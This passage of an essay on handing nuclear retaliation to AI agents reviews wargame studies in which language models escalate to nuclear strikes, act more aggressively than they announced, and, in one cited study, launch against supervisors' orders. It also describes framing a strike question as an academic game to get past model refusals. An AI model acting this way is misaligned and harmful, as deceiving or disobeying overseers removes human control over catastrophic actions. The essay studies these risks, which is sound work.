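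The finding about vague instructions may carry over better, because it concerns how people avoid facing what they are asking for. A leader can more easily hide the meaning of her order from herself if she tells a learning system to "preserve deterrence" and lets it choose the targets than if she has to write "destroy these ten cities if five bombs explode here." The finding about refusals is harder to apply to missile crews. Ordinary people refused to cheat for a stranger more than half the time, but missile crews have trained to obey and may believe they are defending their country.

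Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where players must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In some ways, that game is closer to preventing a war than lying about a die roll is. The article also describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who had to choose someone to share out money for them tended to choose whoever would give away the least. Human intermediaries can therefore also let people get a selfish result without producing it themselves, so a leader who relies on obedient officers already has some moral distance.

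### Sparing the crews

Automation does have a moral advantage for the officers it replaces. Kenny's complaint about what deterrence requires of decent servicemen would not apply to a fully automatic system, because nobody would have to spend years rehearsing a massacre or wondering whether they could go through with it. Even if the threat is no less wrong, fewer people have to be ready to carry it out. Those who believe that such readiness corrupts a person should count this as a benefit.

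The benefit of relieving crews of the decision to fire is smaller if the system is only partly automatic. Perimeter still needed a team in its bunker, and any device needs engineers who know what they are maintaining. Relieving the crews also removes the chance that an officer will refuse to fire, so after an attack only the machine could withhold retaliation.

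## What changes if the machine can reason and refuse?

A fixed-rule device retaliates whenever its sensors register the conditions for firing, and it has no view of what it does. A system built on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to produce more, may be different. It can weigh reasons in writing, recommend an action, or decline an instruction, so a leader who put one in charge of retaliation might seem to have appointed a deputy.

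Kavka wrote only about machines "programmed to retaliate automatically", so he did not need to ask what they would think of the order to retaliate. Extending his argument to a machine that can reason creates a dilemma for the leader.

If the system is only a tool, its reasoning is one more mechanism between the switch and the missiles. The leader has still arranged for millions of people to die if there is an attack, as she would have with an irrevocable device. The intention still belongs to her and to anyone who helped her switch the system on.

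If the machine is an agent with good values, Kavka's second paradox applies to it. It would see conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so it couldn't rationally intend to, and nobody could rely on it to fire. The threat wouldn't deter an enemy that knew this. If the enemy wrongly believed that the machine would fire, the leader's threat would be a bluff, and publishing evidence of the machine's good character would help to expose it.

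If the machine is an agent willing to retaliate, its makers have made something disposed to commit a massacre. The leader keeps her own virtue but creates a corrupt agent, whereas Kavka's defender had to corrupt herself.

She can't escape by using a machine that is decent but obedient, even if it intends only to obey orders, as Dworkin said of officers under a bluffing leader. A deputy that would destroy a city whenever someone told it to isn't decent, and one with no values of its own is a tool.

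A leader could give a decent machine false information, so that it would always believe a strike on the enemy's cities would prevent further attacks. It could then fire from good motives. Lewis thought a president might rightly counterattack for a similar reason, because he couldn't rule out that doing so would save lives. But the leader would know that the killing was useless, so the wrongful intention would be hers alone, and she would also have deceived the machine acting for her.

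Real systems may also fall between a tool and an agent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that military systems built on language models take over some of the authority to make moral and legal choices, because they can decide when to consult a human and have to interpret the rules they work under. The model has to interpret even a written rule about when to ask for permission. An order to "retaliate if the country is attacked" leaves such a system to decide what counts as an attack and how much retaliation is enough. The leader intends retaliation in general but may not have intended the particular strike the machine selects.

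### Is making a corrupt agent worse than hiring one?

Kavka's alternative to a machine was a person known to be eager for revenge. A leader who appoints a vengeful general uses a vice the general already has, whereas a leader who trains a machine to be willing to destroy cities creates that vice. Creating it seems worse, just as raising a child to be a murderer would be worse than hiring an adult who already was one.

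The general can also take some of the blame. He accepted the post knowing what it was for, and he could resign or repent. If a machine can't be held responsible, all the blame stays with the people who made it and the leader who used it. People can also copy the machine, and it can keep running long after everyone who approved it has died.

The machine may have some moral advantages over the general. Appointing him rewards his vengefulness and gives him a reason to keep it, and if there is a war, he becomes a mass murderer. If the machine has no mind, training it corrupts nobody. Its makers might also be able to confine its willingness to kill to one situation, which is hard to do with a man's temper, but they would have to show that they had succeeded. Kavka noted that forming a deterrent intention may bring risks of other evil acts, and training a machine to treat a massacre as acceptable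 could bring the same risks.

The trouble with this defence is that training the machine avoids corrupting anyone only if the machine isn't really an agent. In that case it is a tool, and the leader is no better placed than if she had wired a bomb. A machine that is more like a person can bear more of the blame, but making it murderous is also worse. On balance, making a corrupt agent looks like a greater wrong than hiring one. It also lacks the sacrifice that Kavka found admirable in self-corruption, because the maker gives up nothing.

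### Do language models intend anything?

The morality of deterrence depends on intentions, which are settled plans to act. Having an intention requires intentionality, the property of being about something, because a person or machine cannot intend to strike Moscow unless one of its internal states, such as a belief, is about Moscow. Anyone who denies that language models have intentionality must therefore also deny that they have intentions.

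*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) is sceptical that machines have intentionality, agency or moral responsibility. Broadly following the philosopher John Searle, it treats intentionality as a relation between a subject and an object that means something to that subject, so having internal states that represent things isn't enough. The sampling in the title is how a language model writes. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program then draws one, usually with some randomness.

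*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words often have a definite meaning only because the speaker has a specific intention, such as to refer to one of two things an ambiguous phrase could mean. Mandelkern and Linzen had suggested that a much less demanding intention would be enough, merely to belong to a community of speakers. The paper argues that this may settle which language someone is speaking, but not what an ambiguous phrase refers to. It accepts that speakers can have the necessary intentions without being able to describe them. Language models describe intentions fluently, but nobody is sure that they have any.

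On the other side, Grindrod applies the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a form of words has intentionality, or is about something, if it performs its function through a mapping between the words and the world. Grindrod argues that models produce words by exploiting such a mapping, so their words have intentionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this argument but objects that it doesn't show that a model performs the mapping intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that these systems have genuine intentionality or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. That seems to describe the evidence correctly, though a lack of strong evidence doesn't prove that these systems have no minds.

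A machine may be able to threaten retaliation without having a mind. If Kavka's conditions for a group's intention also apply to machines, a model would intend to retaliate if it controlled missiles, had plans for retaliation and would probably follow them, whatever happened inside it. An intention in this thin sense is enough to frighten an enemy, but probably not enough to make the machine blameworthy. Researchers can at least begin to test whether a model has such an intention, because that depends on how it would behave.

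### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

When researchers say that a model "chose" a nuclear strike, they mean that its output named that option. In an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, and in rare cases they chose nuclear strikes.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do, then simultaneously chose actions, which didn't have to match their announcements. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

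In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Nuclear threats and strikes didn't deter well, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them.

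Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few to establish all of this firmly. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, because the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers evidence that the setup matters. League and Dawson gave two AI players a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear strikes occurred only in a third version, in which that side also had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they don't know which difference from Payne's design was responsible for the different results.

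Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives wars. This seriously limits the games' use for predicting what presidents will do, but it matters much less to a leader considering giving the decision to a language model.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked single questions instead of running games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, with different countries in the leading role. It asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and the version of Claude tested never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.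 Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. The questions were multiple choice, with no option to negotiate on conditions or ask for more information, and no human experts answered them for comparison.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found far higher rates with a starker question. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or morality in the instructions. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused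 to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

With instructions in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, but never when the sides were level or its own was winning. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when its side was about to win.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare how the same model behaved in different settings:

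| Setting | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, multiple-choice questions on escalation | under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, final move against a country without nuclear weapons, in English | 100% of runs |

The figures measure different things, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. But they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either willing or unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that its training taught it to prefer restraint, and that facing certain defeat at a deadline was enough to overcome that preference. Even then, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

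None of these studies asked a model to decide, as a retaliation-agent would have to, whether to destroy an enemy's cities after its own country had been destroyed. They also didn't test the newest models. The only test of autumn 2026 models seems to be an informal one by a commentator, Fitoussi (2026). Fitoussi reports in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* that Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to order a strike depended heavily on the nationality of the civilians it would kill.

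### A deputy that nobody can predict

An intention is supposed to be settled, but these models' answers often change when a question is repeated. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, it chose a nuclear option sometimes but not always. People might be inconsistent too if they faced the same crisis five times without remembering it. But a leader who wants a reliable retaliator would have no reason to replace an unpredictable officer with a machine that is also unpredictable.

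Suppose first that the machine may relent. It could still deter, since even a small chance of retaliation may be enough when the enemy has so much to lose. Morally, the leader would be in much the same position as the undecided prime minister, except that nobody would ask her to decide when the time came. McMahan's principle against risking a wrong would still count against her, even though she wouldn't be relying on anyone's settled intention and might seem to have achieved existential deterrence at last.

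A machine that escalates is more dangerous, because it may start the war it was meant to prevent. If the invented country had one crisis, and the machine had even a 1 per cent chance of launching without having been attacked, that would add 2 million expected deaths, equal to the total expected under the sincere threat. The rates in these studies aren't estimates of what a machine would do with real missiles, but they give no reason to assume the true figure is below 1 per cent.

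Deterrence also depends on the enemy's being safer if it doesn't attack. Let r again be the chance of retaliation after an attack and C the cost to the enemy, and let f be the chance that the machine strikes even if there is no attack. The enemy loses r × C on average by attacking and f × C by holding back, so it is deterred from seeking a gain G only when

(r − f) × C > G.

If the machine is about as likely to fire whether or not the enemy attacks, its threat, however terrible, gives the enemy no reason to hold back. The enemy may even fear an unprovoked strike enough to attack first, hoping to destroy some of the missiles.

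Payne also found that when Claude chose actions at the lower levels of escalation, they matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, which included the first nuclear steps, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An enemy facing such a machine couldn't tell from its warnings when it would use nuclear weapons.

Clear orders may not keep such a machine within limits. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, found that models acting on their own in simulations can violate instructions and their superiors' commands, and that stronger reasoning often makes catastrophic behaviour more likely. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the study ran 14,400 simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that it tested 12 models and that some launched nuclear strikes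 against a supervisor's orders. All of those models are now old. Still, a machine that ignores an order to hold fire might also ignore an order to retaliate.

The obvious remedy would be to train the machine to be dependable, and Touchent's study suggests what that could involve. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning and had no need to strike, it launched in 12 of 30 runs in English. In 13 of the 30, its written reasoning used words such as "genocide", "civilians" or "disproportionate", although the instructions contained no such language. It launched in only one of those 13 runs, but in 11 of the other 17. Touchent doesn't claim that the words caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasoning and decision together.

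The restraint was easy to change. When the question was asked in English, the model launched 40 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding one to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. When the question itself was in Japanese, the model never launched. The makers of a machine might therefore need only a one-sentence instruction where Kavka's defender needed a programme of re-education that might well fail. To be sure the machine would fire, they would have to find whatever made it hesitate over the dead and remove it.
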